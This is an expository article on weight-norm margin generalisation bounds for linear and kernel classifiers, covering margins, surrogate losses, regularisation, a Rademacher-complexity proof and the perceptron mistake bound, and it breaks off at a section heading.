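# Weight-norm generalisation bounds for linear classifiers, and whether they track test error

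## What are a linear classifier, its margin and its test error?

A weight-norm generalisation bound is a theorem about linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of their features. The theorem limits how much worse such a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. In the standard version, the difference is at most a constant times the product of the weight vector's length and the longest input's length, divided by the square root of the number of training examples. The theorem can be true whether or not this product rises and falls with the mistakes a classifier makes.

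### Scores and margins

Each input is a vector x of d numbers, called features, and has a label y of +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, also of d numbers. It computes a score, the inner product ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and predicts the score's sign. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat surface called a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions), which passes through the origin and is perpendicular to w. The classifier predicts +1 for inputs on the side that w points towards.

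A surface through the origin is often a poor fit, so many classifiers add a constant b, the bias or intercept, and predict sign(⟨w,x⟩ + b). The same theory applies, because appending a feature that always equals 1 to every input and b to the weight vector makes their inner product exactly ⟨w,x⟩ + b (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning*, 2014). However, this changes both lengths in the bound. The weight norm ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²) becomes √(‖w‖² + b²), and the input length ‖x‖ becomes √(‖x‖² + 1).

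Some software penalises b along with the weights during training, and some does not. LIBLINEAR, a library for large linear problems described in *LIBLINEAR* (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2008), has no bias by default. If the user asks for one, the library adds it as an extra feature and penalises b too, unless the user switches that off, which some methods have allowed since version 2.40. *Linear Models*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, has a table of solvers with a row headed "Penalize the intercept (bad)", where the intercept is b. LIBLINEAR is the only solver with a yes in that row.

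Linear classifiers can also draw curved boundaries if the features are transformed first. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the label is +1 when exactly one of them is 1 and −1 otherwise. No straight line separates the two classes. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature, as scikit-learn's guide does, allows the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½, which is +½ on (0,1) and (1,0) and −½ on (0,0) and (1,1). A linear classifier on the transformed input φ(x) = (1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) can therefore classify all four inputs correctly.

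A kernel method does the same thing without computing φ(x) explicitly. For the support vector machine, a common way of training a linear classifier, *Margins and SVMs* (Sutherland, 2023) derives that the trained weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ. The score of a new input x is then Σαᵢyᵢ⟨xᵢ,x⟩, which depends on the inputs only through inner products. Replacing each inner product with a kernel, a function k(x,x′) = ⟨φ(x),φ(x′)⟩, gives the score of a linear classifier on φ(x), even if φ(x) has infinitely many coordinates. The squared norms can also be computed from the kernel, since ‖w‖² is the double sum of αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ,xⱼ) and ‖φ(x)‖² is k(x,x). A theorem about the norms of linear classifiers therefore also applies to kernel classifiers, with φ(x) in place of x.

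The margin of a labelled point is its score times its label, y⟨w,x⟩. Stanford CS221's lecture slides *Linear classification* describe the score as how confident the classifier is in predicting +1, and the margin as how correct it is. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Dividing the margin by the weight norm gives the geometric margin, y⟨w,x⟩/‖w‖, which is the point's distance from the hyperplane, with a minus sign if the point is on the wrong side.

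For example, let w = (0.3, 0.4) and x = (3, −1). The score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the label is +1, the margin is 0.5. Since ‖w‖ is also 0.5, the geometric margin is 1. If the label is −1, the margin is −0.5 and the geometric margin is −1.

### Test error, and the losses that stand in for it

Training error is the share of training points that the classifier labels wrongly. Test error is the probability that it mislabels a new point drawn at random from the same source. Calculating that probability requires knowing the whole distribution, so practitioners estimate it from the share of mistakes on a test set held back from training. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on four fifths of a text collection with 1,355,191 features. It labelled 3,863 of the 4,000 held-out items correctly, a test error of 3.4%. Such an estimate is sound only if the test set played no part in training or in choosing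 settings. Tang (2026), in the lecture slides *Machine Learning*, sets aside a third portion of the data, the development data, for choosing settings.

The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Hardt and Recht (2021) stress in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that test error is therefore, by definition, training error plus the gap. A generalisation bound limits only the gap. A classifier that gives every input the same label has almost no gap, but it is almost always useless.

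The word "overfitting" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. It usually means a large gap between training and test error, but in Tang's definition, a classifier overfits if some other classifier has a higher training error and a lower test error. A classifier with 8% training error and 10% test error has a gap of only two points, yet it overfits in Tang's sense if another classifier has 9% error on both.

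It would be natural to train a classifier by minimising its number of training mistakes. Unfortunately that problem is NP-hard when no linear classifier gets every training point right, so there is no known algorithm that solves it efficiently in all cases. Solvers minimise a surrogate instead, a loss function that is easier to handle and that has some connection to the number of mistakes. Four losses come up again and again, and each depends on a point only through its margin, m:

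- The 0–1 loss is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Its average over a data set is the error.
- The ramp loss is 1 if m ≤ 0, falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as m goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 after that.
- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m).
- The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), with the natural logarithm.

The middle rows below give the four losses for the example point under its two possible labels. The outer rows give these losses for margins ten times as large.

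| Margin | 0–1 loss | Ramp loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.007 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.974 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The ramp and hinge losses are equal on every correctly classified point. On misclassified points, the ramp loss never exceeds 1, while the hinge loss keeps growing with the size of the wrong score. This growth makes the hinge loss a worse approximation of the error, but it also makes the loss convex, so any local minimum is a global one and the loss is far easier to minimise. The ramp loss is not convex, and Sutherland notes that minimising it together with a penalty on the weight norm is also NP-hard. It therefore appears mostly in proofs, while software mostly uses the hinge loss.

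The ramp loss and the hinge loss are always at least as large as the 0–1 loss. The logistic loss falls slightly below it near zero. At a margin of 0, the logistic loss is log 2, about 0.693, while the 0–1 loss is 1. Dividing the logistic loss by log 2 fixes this, and the average of any of these losses on new data, called the test loss, is then an upper bound on the test error. The test loss and test error can still behave quite differently, because test loss depends on the size of the scores and test error depends only on their signs.

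### Multiplying the weights by ten

Multiplying w by 10 (and b, if there is one) makes every score ten times as large but changes no score's sign, so the classifier gives every input the same label as before. In the example, the weight vector goes from (0.3, 0.4) to (3, 4), and its norm from 0.5 to 5. The same holds for any positive factor c, since sign(⟨cw,x⟩) = sign(⟨w,x⟩). As Sutherland remarks, only the confidence changes. The geometric margin is also unchanged, because the factor cancels.

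The multiplication does change the logistic loss. On the example point, the loss falls from 0.474 to 0.007 if the label is +1 and rises from 0.974 to 5.007 if the label is −1. Whether the average loss rises or falls depends on the mix of correct and incorrect predictions. If ten test points all have scores of size 0.5 and the classifier gets two of them wrong, the average rises from 0.574 to 1.007. If it gets only one wrong, the average falls slightly, from 0.524 to 0.507. The test error stays at 20% in the first case and 10% in the second.

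Two weight vectors that point the same way define the same classifier, whatever their lengths, so linear classifiers can make the same sets of predictions at every weight norm above zero. We can use the weight norm to learn about test error only after something else has fixed the scale of the weights.

The threshold of 1 in the hinge and ramp losses could fix the scale of the weights, but not on its own. Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels them all correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David take the weight vector of any such classifier and divide it by its smallest margin on the training set, γ. Every margin is then at least 1, and the hinge loss is zero. Hardt and Recht accordingly observe that requiring a margin of 1 is inconsequential unless training also penalises large vectors. Such a penalty favours shorter vectors. The shortest vector w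 that gives every training point a margin of at least 1 has its decision boundary at distance 1/‖w‖ from the nearest training point, so a small norm means that the two classes lie far apart.

### Regularised training

Solvers usually supply the penalty by minimising

(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over all weight vectors w, where n is the number of training points and λ, a positive number, is the regularisation strength. With the hinge loss this is the support vector machine; with the logistic loss it is regularised logistic regression. Multiplying w by 10 now multiplies the penalty by 100, so a longer vector has a lower objective only if the average loss drops by more than the penalty rises.

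Instead of adding a penalty, one can minimise the average loss over vectors with ‖w‖ ≤ B. Sutherland points out that for any B there is some λ that gives the same solution, and vice versa, though no simple formula converts one into the other. This equivalence is useful because theorems tend to cover all vectors up to length B, while in software the user sets λ.

LIBLINEAR sets the regularisation strength with a constant C instead of λ, and minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ loss. Dividing this objective by Cn does not change which w minimises it, and gives (1/n) Σ loss + (1/(2Cn))‖w‖². With the penalty written as (λ/2)‖w‖², this means λ = 1/(Cn), so a large C gives weak regularisation. The C in scikit-learn's logistic regression works the same way.

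Because λ in that formula depends on n as well as C, an experimenter who adds data without changing C also weakens the regularisation. With C = 1, λ is 0.001 for 1,000 training points and 0.00001 for 100,000. Notation also varies. The development version of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* replaces C with alpha = 1/C, which makes λ equal to alpha/n. Sutherland writes the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the half, so a λ of 0.01 in those notes corresponds to 0.02 in the objective above.

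The regularisation path is the set of exact solutions for all positive values of λ. With the hinge or logistic loss and a penalty on every weight, each λ has exactly one solution, so the path is a single curve of weight vectors. These vectors get longer or stay the same length as λ falls.

A solver reaches a point on this path by repeated small corrections. Gradient descent, the basic method, starts from some weight vector, often all zeros. At each step, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and moves the opposite way by a length set by a step size η. The stochastic version saves time by using one random training point per step. For the regularised hinge loss, Hardt and Recht show that each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ and adds ηyᵢxᵢ if the chosen point has a margin below 1. Solvers generally stop when a convergence test passes or when they reach a cap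 on iterations. If a solver stops too soon, its weight vector is not on the regularisation path, and the vector's norm can differ from that of the true minimum.

### The question

The data radius R is the largest Euclidean norm of any input. Some authors instead use the radius of the smallest ball that contains the inputs, which can be less than R. The product ‖w‖R is the part of the bound that depends on the classifier and the data, apart from the sample size. Does ‖w‖R rise and fall with test error when someone changes λ, the data or the solver?

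For arbitrary weight vectors, the norm product cannot track test error, because multiplying a trained classifier's weights by ten makes the norm product ten times as large without changing any prediction. If the two do move together, it is because of which weight vectors training produces, and that depends on the loss, the penalty and when the solver stops.

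## What does the norm bound say, and how is it proved?

Choose a length W before looking at any data. Then draw n labelled points independently from one distribution, whose inputs all have norm at most R. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every weight vector w with ‖w‖ ≤ W satisfies

test error of w ≤ average ramp loss of w on the training set + 2WR/√n + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove a slightly more general form of this bound. Their ramp loss falls to zero at a margin of γ instead of 1, and their middle term is 2WR/(γ√n). Dividing w by γ turns their version into the one above.

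The right side uses the ramp loss because it is never smaller than the 0–1 loss and, unlike the 0–1 loss, is continuous. The middle term, called the norm term, contains the norm product. The last term, called the confidence term, allows for an unrepresentative sample and depends only on n and δ.

The theorem does not depend on the training algorithm. The inequality holds for any classifier whose norm is at most W, whether it was fully optimised, came from a solver that stopped early, or was chosen by hand.

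Take n = 10,000, R = 10 and δ = 0.05. The confidence term is then about 0.04, and the norm term is W/5.

| W | Norm term | Norm term plus confidence term | Distance from the boundary at which a point's ramp loss reaches zero, if ‖w‖ = W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.2 |

With W = 0.5, a classifier with an average ramp loss of 0.05 has a test error of at most about 0.19. With W = 5, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous. The norm term shrinks only as 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.10 for W = 5 would take a million training points.

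The last column shows the drawback of a small W. A point has zero ramp loss only if it lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary on the correct side. At W = 0.5, that distance is 2, in a data set of radius 10. If many points lie closer than that, the ramp loss is large and the bound is weak again.

### Rademacher complexity

For a single w chosen before the data arrive, the average ramp loss on 10,000 points is very likely to be close to its expected value. Training breaks this argument, because it picks w for its low loss on those same points. The proof therefore limits the largest gap that any allowed w can have:

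Φ = the maximum over ‖w‖ ≤ W of (expected ramp loss of w − average ramp loss of w on the sample).

Bandeira and colleagues introduce the main tool with a thought experiment. They split the sample at random into two halves and subtract the average loss of w on one half from its average loss on the other. Each point's loss has a plus or minus sign in this difference, depending on its half, so a random split amounts to putting random signs on the losses. If the losses of some w correlate strongly with the random signs, that w can do much better on one half than on the other, and low training loss is weak evidence of low test loss.

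The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F of functions, on a sample x₁, …, xₙ, measures this:

Rad(F) = the average over random signs of [ the maximum over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ) ],

where each sign σᵢ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, put 2/n where this definition has 1/n, and take the absolute value of the sum, so constants differ between papers.

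An example with two points shows how the complexity behaves. Let F be the linear functions x ↦ ⟨w,x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). If both signs are plus, the best w is (0.71, 0.71), which gives ½(0.71 + 0.71) = 0.71. For any other signs, negating the matching coordinates of w gives the same value, so the complexity is 0.71. Now let both points be (1, 0). When the signs agree, the best w gives 1. When they differ, the two terms cancel and every w gives 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the complexity is 0.5. It is lower because every function in F gives identical inputs the same score and so cannot match signs that differ.

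### The proof

Ramp losses lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one training point changes the average ramp loss of any w, and therefore Φ, by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, if changing any one of n independent variables moves a quantity by at most 1/n, the quantity exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound to δ gives t = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), so with probability at least 1 − δ, Φ exceeds its mean by at most t.

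The mean of Φ still involves the unknown distribution. To remove it, imagine a second sample of n points from the same source, usually called a ghost sample. The expected loss of w is its average loss on the ghost sample, averaged over all possible ghost samples. Taking this outer average after the maximum instead of before it can only raise the result. The mean of Φ is therefore at most the mean of

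the maximum over w of (1/n) Σ (ramp loss on ghost point i − ramp loss on real point i).

Real and ghost points come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th pair leaves the mean unchanged. The swap flips the sign of the i-th difference, so multiplying every difference by a random sign also leaves the mean unchanged. Splitting the maximum into one for the ghost sample and one for the real sample then gives two equal terms, each the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, averaged over samples. This step, called symmetrisation, produces the factor of 2 in the norm term.

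A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces that average with the complexity on the actual training inputs, which also changes by at most 1/n when one point changes. Splitting δ equally between the two uses gives each a deviation of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). This deviation counts once for Φ and twice for the complexity, which is multiplied by 2 in the bound, so the confidence term is 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). With the second use, R need only be the largest norm in the training set. If R is a known limit on the norm of every possible input, the second use is unnecessary and the confidence term shrinks to √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.012 in the example instead of 0.041.

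The next step passes from ramp losses to scores. The ramp loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than the margin does. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying a 1-Lipschitz function to every member of a class does not raise its Rademacher complexity. The proof in Bandeira and colleagues removes the ramp from one point at a time. Averaging over the last sign alone gives half of a maximum over pairs of weight vectors, w and w′, in which the last point contributes its ramp loss under w minus its ramp loss under w′. This difference is at most the absolute difference between the two margins. Swapping w and w′ leaves the other terms unchanged, so the absolute value can be dropped. The last point now contributes a difference of margins instead of ramp losses, and the same argument applies to each remaining point.

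The remaining term is the average of the maximum of (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩. Multiplying the random sign σᵢ by the fixed label yᵢ gives another random sign, so this average doesn't depend on the labels. For a given W, the norm term is therefore the same whether the labels are real or random. The labels can affect the bound only through the ramp loss and the W needed for a good fit.

Contraction can give a loose bound. Ramp losses lie between 0 and 1, so their complexity is at most ½ for any W, but WR/√n grows in proportion to W. The constant in the contraction step also depends on how complexity is defined. Bartlett and Mendelson's definition includes an absolute value, which introduces another factor of 2, and their margin theorem has a norm term of 4WR/√n for the ramp loss.

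The same proof also bounds the test hinge loss, because the hinge loss is 1-Lipschitz too. But the confidence term is proportional to the largest possible loss, which is now 1 + WR. In the example with W = 0.5, the largest possible loss is 6 instead of 1.

The linear step takes one line:

(1/n) E max⟨w, Σσᵢxᵢ⟩ = (W/n) E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (W/n) √(E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖²) = (W/n) √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ WR/√n,

where E is the average over the signs and the maximum is over ‖w‖ ≤ W. The initial equality comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, and w reaches that limit by pointing along the signed sum. Jensen's inequality allows the average to move inside the square root. Expanding the squared length gives the terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ,xⱼ⟩. Those with i ≠ j average to zero, since two independent signs agree as often as they disagree, and those with i = j add up to Σ‖xᵢ‖². Finally,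 each ‖xᵢ‖² is at most R².

The square root of n appears because the cross terms vanish. The signed sum is a random walk of n steps, each of length at most R, so it typically ends within about R√n of its start rather than Rn. Dividing by n gives R/√n.

### The largest norm and the typical norm

Before its final inequality, the linear step gives W√(Σ‖xᵢ‖²)/n, which equals W/√n times the root-mean-square norm of the inputs (the square root of their average squared length). The largest norm R enters only as a convenient upper limit on the root-mean-square norm. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) and Wang's *Norm-constrained Hypothesis Class* both stop before this last inequality, and Wang's version assumes only that the average squared norm is finite.

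A single outlier can make the largest norm much bigger than the root-mean-square norm. Suppose that 9,999 inputs have norm 1 and one has norm 100. The largest norm is 100, but the root-mean-square norm is √(19,999/10,000), about 1.41. For W = 1, the norm term is 2 using the largest norm and 0.028 using the root-mean-square norm. Without the outlier, both would be 0.02. For a fixed weight vector, the outlier multiplies ‖w‖R by 100 but raises the root-mean-square version by only 41%.

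The two versions are equal when every input has the same norm, as with a Gaussian kernel, where k(x,x) = 1 for every x. For kernels in general, Bandeira and colleagues write the sharper quantity as W√(Σk(xᵢ,xᵢ))/n, where the sum is the trace of the kernel matrix.

The linear step can also treat a bias b separately. *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry* (2025) gives a version of the proof with separate limits on ‖w‖ and |b|. If |b| ≤ B, the bias adds (B/n) times the average of |Σσᵢ| to the complexity. This is at most B/√n, so the total is at most (WR + B)/√n. Appending a constant feature instead gives √(W² + B²)·√(R² + 1)/√n, which is never smaller. With W = 0.5, R = 10 and B = 5, the numerators are 10 and 50.5. For n = 10,000, the norm term is 0.20 with separate limits and 1.01, which is vacuous, with the constant feature.

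### Why W has to come before the data

The theorem concerns a set of weight vectors chosen independently of the sample, so the guarantee of 1 − δ no longer applies if W is replaced by the measured norm of a trained classifier. For each fixed W, the inequality may fail on a share δ of possible samples, and those samples can differ from one W to another. Choosing W after seeing the data might select a value for which the inequality fails on this sample, so the overall chance of failure can exceed δ.

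For a given regularisation strength λ, W = √(2/λ) is a valid choice that can be made in advance. The zero vector has a hinge loss of 1 on every point, so the minimum of the regularised objective is at most 1. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² at that minimum is therefore also at most 1, which means ‖w‖ ≤ √(2/λ). This limit can be very loose. For λ = 0.001 it is 44.7, which gives a norm term of 8.9 in the example with R = 10.

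A better solution is to apply the theorem to a grid of norms. The grid can have 20 values, doubling from 0.01 to about 5,243, each with a failure probability of δ/20. By the union bound, the chance that the bound fails for any of them is at most δ. One can then train a classifier, round its norm up to the next grid value and use that value as W. For a trained norm of 0.5, the next value is 0.64. The norm term rises from 0.10 to 0.128 and the confidence term from 0.041 to 0.055, for a total of 0.18 instead of 0.14. A grid with steps of 10% needs about 140 values to cover the same range, and reduces the total to at most 0.173. The extra values add little to the confidence term because their number enters only through the square root of a logarithm.

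Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, build this correction into the theorem. Their bound fixes the norm limit and holds for all margin thresholds γ at once. Since only the ratio W/γ matters, this amounts to fixing the threshold at 1 and allowing every norm. In that form, the test error is at most the share of training points with a margin below 1, plus

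4‖w‖R/√n + √(log(log₂(4‖w‖R))/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here ‖w‖ is the norm of the trained classifier. This bound has a 4 in place of the 2, adds a double logarithm that hardly grows, and counts every margin below 1 as a full mistake in the training term. For ‖w‖ = 0.5 in the running example, the three added terms come to 0.22. We can therefore use the trained norm with only a modest loosening of the bound, so the need to fix W in advance does not by itself make the norm product useless as a measure.

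The set of weight vectors also need not be centred at zero. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding one fixed function f to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the extra term Σσᵢf(xᵢ) is the same for every member and averages to zero. The weight vectors within distance W of any fixed vector w₀ therefore have the same complexity as those within W of zero. If w₀ has norm 50 and W is 0.5, every vector in the shifted set is about a hundred times as long as the longest in the original set, but the norm term is still 0.10.

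Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the bound does not show that low-norm functions are easier to learn than high-norm ones. The bound is lower for weight vectors closer to a point chosen before seeing the data, and that point is zero only by convention. Whether zero is a good choice depends on whether some low-norm weight vector has low ramp loss on the given problem, which the theorem does not determine.

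### Other norms, and how tight the complexity is

Some methods limit the ℓ1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which tends to make many weights exactly zero. If ‖w‖₁ ≤ W₁ and no coordinate of any input is larger than M in absolute value, the complexity is at most

W₁M √(2 log(2d)/n).

The proof differs only in the linear step. With a limited ℓ1 norm, the best w puts all its weight on the coordinate of the signed sum that is largest in absolute value. Each of the d coordinates can be positive or negative, so the complexity is the average of a maximum over 2d random sums. Massart's lemma, a standard result on such maxima, gives the logarithm in the bound.

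In a later part of *Norm-constrained Hypothesis Class*, Haoyu Zhang compares the two versions when only s of the d weights are nonzero and all weights and coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value. The ℓ1 version gives s√(2 log(2d)/n), and the Euclidean version gives √(sd/n). With 100,000 features and s = 10, these are 49/√n and 1,000/√n. But the Euclidean figure assumes that an input's coordinates can all have absolute value 1. If the inputs are short texts with at most 100 nonzero coordinates each, ‖x‖ is at most 10, and the Euclidean version gives 32/√n, which is smaller than the ℓ1 version's 49/√n. Zhang also cautions that comparing two upper bounds is only a heuristic.

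Both are cases of a general result. For p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm is ‖w‖_p = (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(1/p), and its dual exponent p* satisfies 1/p + 1/p* = 1. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, take the table of training inputs, compute the Euclidean length of each feature's column of n values, and then take the ℓp* norm of those d lengths. Call the result D. If ‖w‖_p ≤ W, the complexity is between WD/(√2·n) and c·WD/n, where the constant c depends on p:

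- for p = 1, c is √(2 log(2d));
- for p between 1 and 2, c is between √(p*/e) and √((p* + 1)/e), apart from p = 2 itself, where it is exactly 1;
- for p above 2, c is 1.

The constant grows without limit as p approaches 1, and at p = 1 a factor involving the logarithm of d replaces it. Awasthi and colleagues use an artificial data set to show that this logarithm is necessary. The data set has n points and 2ⁿ features, and each possible pattern of n signs is the column of values for one feature. Whatever the random signs are, one feature matches them exactly, so the complexity is W no matter how large n is. They add that so many features would be unrealistic in most applications.

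For the Euclidean norm, D is √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²), the same quantity as in the linear step. The true complexity is therefore between 71% and 100% of W√(Σ‖xᵢ‖²)/n. In the two-point examples, perpendicular inputs reach the upper limit and identical inputs reach the lower one. The complexity has no such lower bound relative to WR/√n, which uses the largest norm, R. In the data set with one outlier, WR/√n is 1 for W = 1, while the complexity is at most 0.014.

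Kakade and colleagues obtain the same rate in online learning, where points arrive one at a time and the algorithm updates w after each. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed w. For a convex 1-Lipschitz loss and vectors of norm at most W, they show that a gradient method has regret at most WR√n, or WR/√n per point. This bound holds for any sequence of points, so it requires no random sample and no symmetrisation.

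These lower bounds apply to the class of scores, and to the member of it that follows the random signs best. A trained classifier may be far from that worst case. The estimate of the complexity of all vectors up to length W therefore can't be made much better, but the gap for the vector that training returns may be much smaller than the norm bound. Sharper theorems partly take advantage of this. For example, the complexity term in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) shrinks when few training points have small margins.

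### A machine-checked proof

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives most of this argument in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It includes the symmetrisation step, a full proof of McDiarmid's inequality and the linear step for both Euclidean and ℓ1 limits, with the same constants as above. Its listed components do not include contraction, which the bound on test error needs to get from scores to ramp losses.

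Their confidence term is also larger. They bound the absolute difference between sample averages and expectations for functions with values between −b and b, which gives a confidence term of b√(2 log(1/δ)/n). For b = 1, this is twice the √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) that McDiarmid's inequality gives for losses between 0 and 1.

The formal proof also had to show that Φ has a well-defined probability distribution, a step textbooks usually skip. This is not automatic, because Φ is a maximum over uncountably many weight vectors. Sonoda and colleagues instead take the maximum over a countable set of parameters that comes arbitrarily close to every other parameter. This gives the same value when the functions vary continuously with the parameters, as linear scores do, so the textbook theorem holds with the same constants.

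## Why is weight norm times data norm used as a measure of complexity?

A bound on the generalisation gap requires a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The classic measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it equals the number of features d, or d + 1 with a bias. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, points out that the VC dimension is not very informative when features outnumber training examples, and that it does not depend on the weight norm. The text collection that Fan and colleagues used has 1,355,191 features and about 16,000 training documents (n), so d/n is about 85. An error bound of that size is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1, yet their classifier had a test error of 3.4%.

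### No feature count and no units

The norm product ‖w‖R does not contain the number of features, d. Adding a million features that are zero on every input changes neither R nor the length of the trained weights. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature vector φ(x) has infinitely many coordinates, but R is 1. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) note in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* that support vector machines with this kernel often do well on new data. A measure based on d cannot explain why.

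By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖w‖R also bounds the size of any score that w can give to an input of norm at most R. The hinge and ramp losses have their threshold at a margin of 1, so ‖w‖R is the largest possible score size in units of that threshold.

The product also has no units. Converting all features from metres to centimetres multiplies R by 100, and dividing the weights by 100 then restores both the original scores and the original value of ‖w‖R. Grønlund and colleagues count this in favour of such bounds, since rescaling the data should not affect generalisation.

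Training does not make this adjustment automatically. Multiplying the inputs by c and dividing the weights by c leaves the loss unchanged but divides the penalty by c², so λ must be c² times as large to give the matching solution. With λ unchanged, the switch to centimetres weakens regularisation by a factor of 10,000. Rescaling the features by different factors can also change the product of the norms. For w = (1, 1) and x = (1, 1), the product is 2. Multiplying only the second feature by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves the score unchanged but raises the product to about 100.

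### The norm product as an inverse margin

Suppose w gives every training point a margin of at least 1. Every geometric margin is then at least γ = 1/‖w‖, so

‖w‖R = R/γ.

The norm product is the size of the data relative to the gap around the decision boundary. For example, with inputs (3, 4) labelled +1 and (−3, 4) labelled −1, the shortest w that gives both a margin of at least 1 is (1/3, 0), which has norm 1/3. Both inputs have norm R = 5 and lie at distance 3 from the boundary, so the norm product, 1/3 × 5, equals the ratio of R to that distance, 5/3.

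Any separating vector can be rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1. Among vectors scaled this way, the shortest gives the widest gap between the classes, and the hard-margin support vector machine finds it. If the data are not separable, or if regularisation is strong, some points lie closer to the boundary than 1/‖w‖. The ratio R/γ with γ = 1/‖w‖ is still meaningful, but a bound must then also count those points.

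The square of this ratio plays the part that d plays in the VC dimension. Suppose that unit vectors through the origin can label k points in every possible way with geometric margins of at least γ. For each pattern of signs σᵢ, some unit vector v has σᵢ⟨v,xᵢ⟩ ≥ γ for every i. Adding these inequalities gives

kγ ≤ ⟨v, Σσᵢxᵢ⟩ ≤ ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖.

The squared length on the right, averaged over random signs, is at most kR², by the random-walk calculation in the proof of the norm bound. So k²γ² ≤ kR², which gives k ≤ (R/γ)². Grønlund and colleagues reach this limit with k perpendicular inputs of length R. For any labels, the unit vector with coordinates ±1/√k along these inputs, with signs matching the labels, has a margin of R/√k on each input. This margin equals γ when k = (R/γ)².

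With ‖w‖ = 0.5 and R = 10, the limit is 25 points, however many features there are. When the number of features d is smaller than (R/γ)², d is the relevant measure instead. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) cites lower bounds on the achievable error that depend on the smaller of d and (R/γ)².

### The perceptron's mistake bound

This ratio first appeared in the analysis of the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. The algorithm starts with w = 0 and goes through the training points one at a time. When y⟨w,x⟩ is zero or negative, it counts a mistake and replaces w with w + yx. Novikoff proved in 1962 that on separable data the number of mistakes is at most (R/γ)², where γ is the smallest geometric margin of some separating vector. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) describes this bound as probably one of the first results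 based on the notion of margin.

The proof compares two estimates of the length of w after M mistakes. Let v be a unit vector with y⟨v,x⟩ ≥ γ on every point.

- Each mistake adds y⟨v,x⟩ ≥ γ to ⟨v,w⟩. After M mistakes, ‖w‖ ≥ ⟨v,w⟩ ≥ Mγ.
- Each mistake changes ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2y⟨w,x⟩ + ‖x‖². The middle term is at most zero, because w had the point wrong. After M mistakes, ‖w‖² ≤ MR².

Together these give M²γ² ≤ MR², so M ≤ (R/γ)².

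In the two-point example, (5/3)² is about 2.8, so the perceptron makes at most two mistakes, and it does make two. The first point has a score of 0, so w becomes (3, 4). The second point then has a margin of −7, so w becomes (6, 0), which labels both points correctly.

The bound contains neither d nor n, and it holds for any order of the points. To get from mistakes to test error, Hardt and Recht present an argument from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book. Run the perceptron over n + 1 random points again and again until it makes no more mistakes. At most (R/γ)² of the points ever triggered an update. Removing any other point would have given the same final w, which labels that point correctly. Since the points are interchangeable, a classifier trained on n points mislabels a new one with a probability of at most the average of (R/γ)², divided by n + 1. (Their own version has a slightly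 larger numerator, because their perceptron also updates on correct points with margins below 1.)

For R/γ = 5 and n = 10,000, the perceptron argument gives a bound of 0.25%, while the norm term 2WR/√n is 10%. But the perceptron argument applies only to separable data and limits only the average test error over many possible training sets.

### Margin bounds from 1999 to 2025

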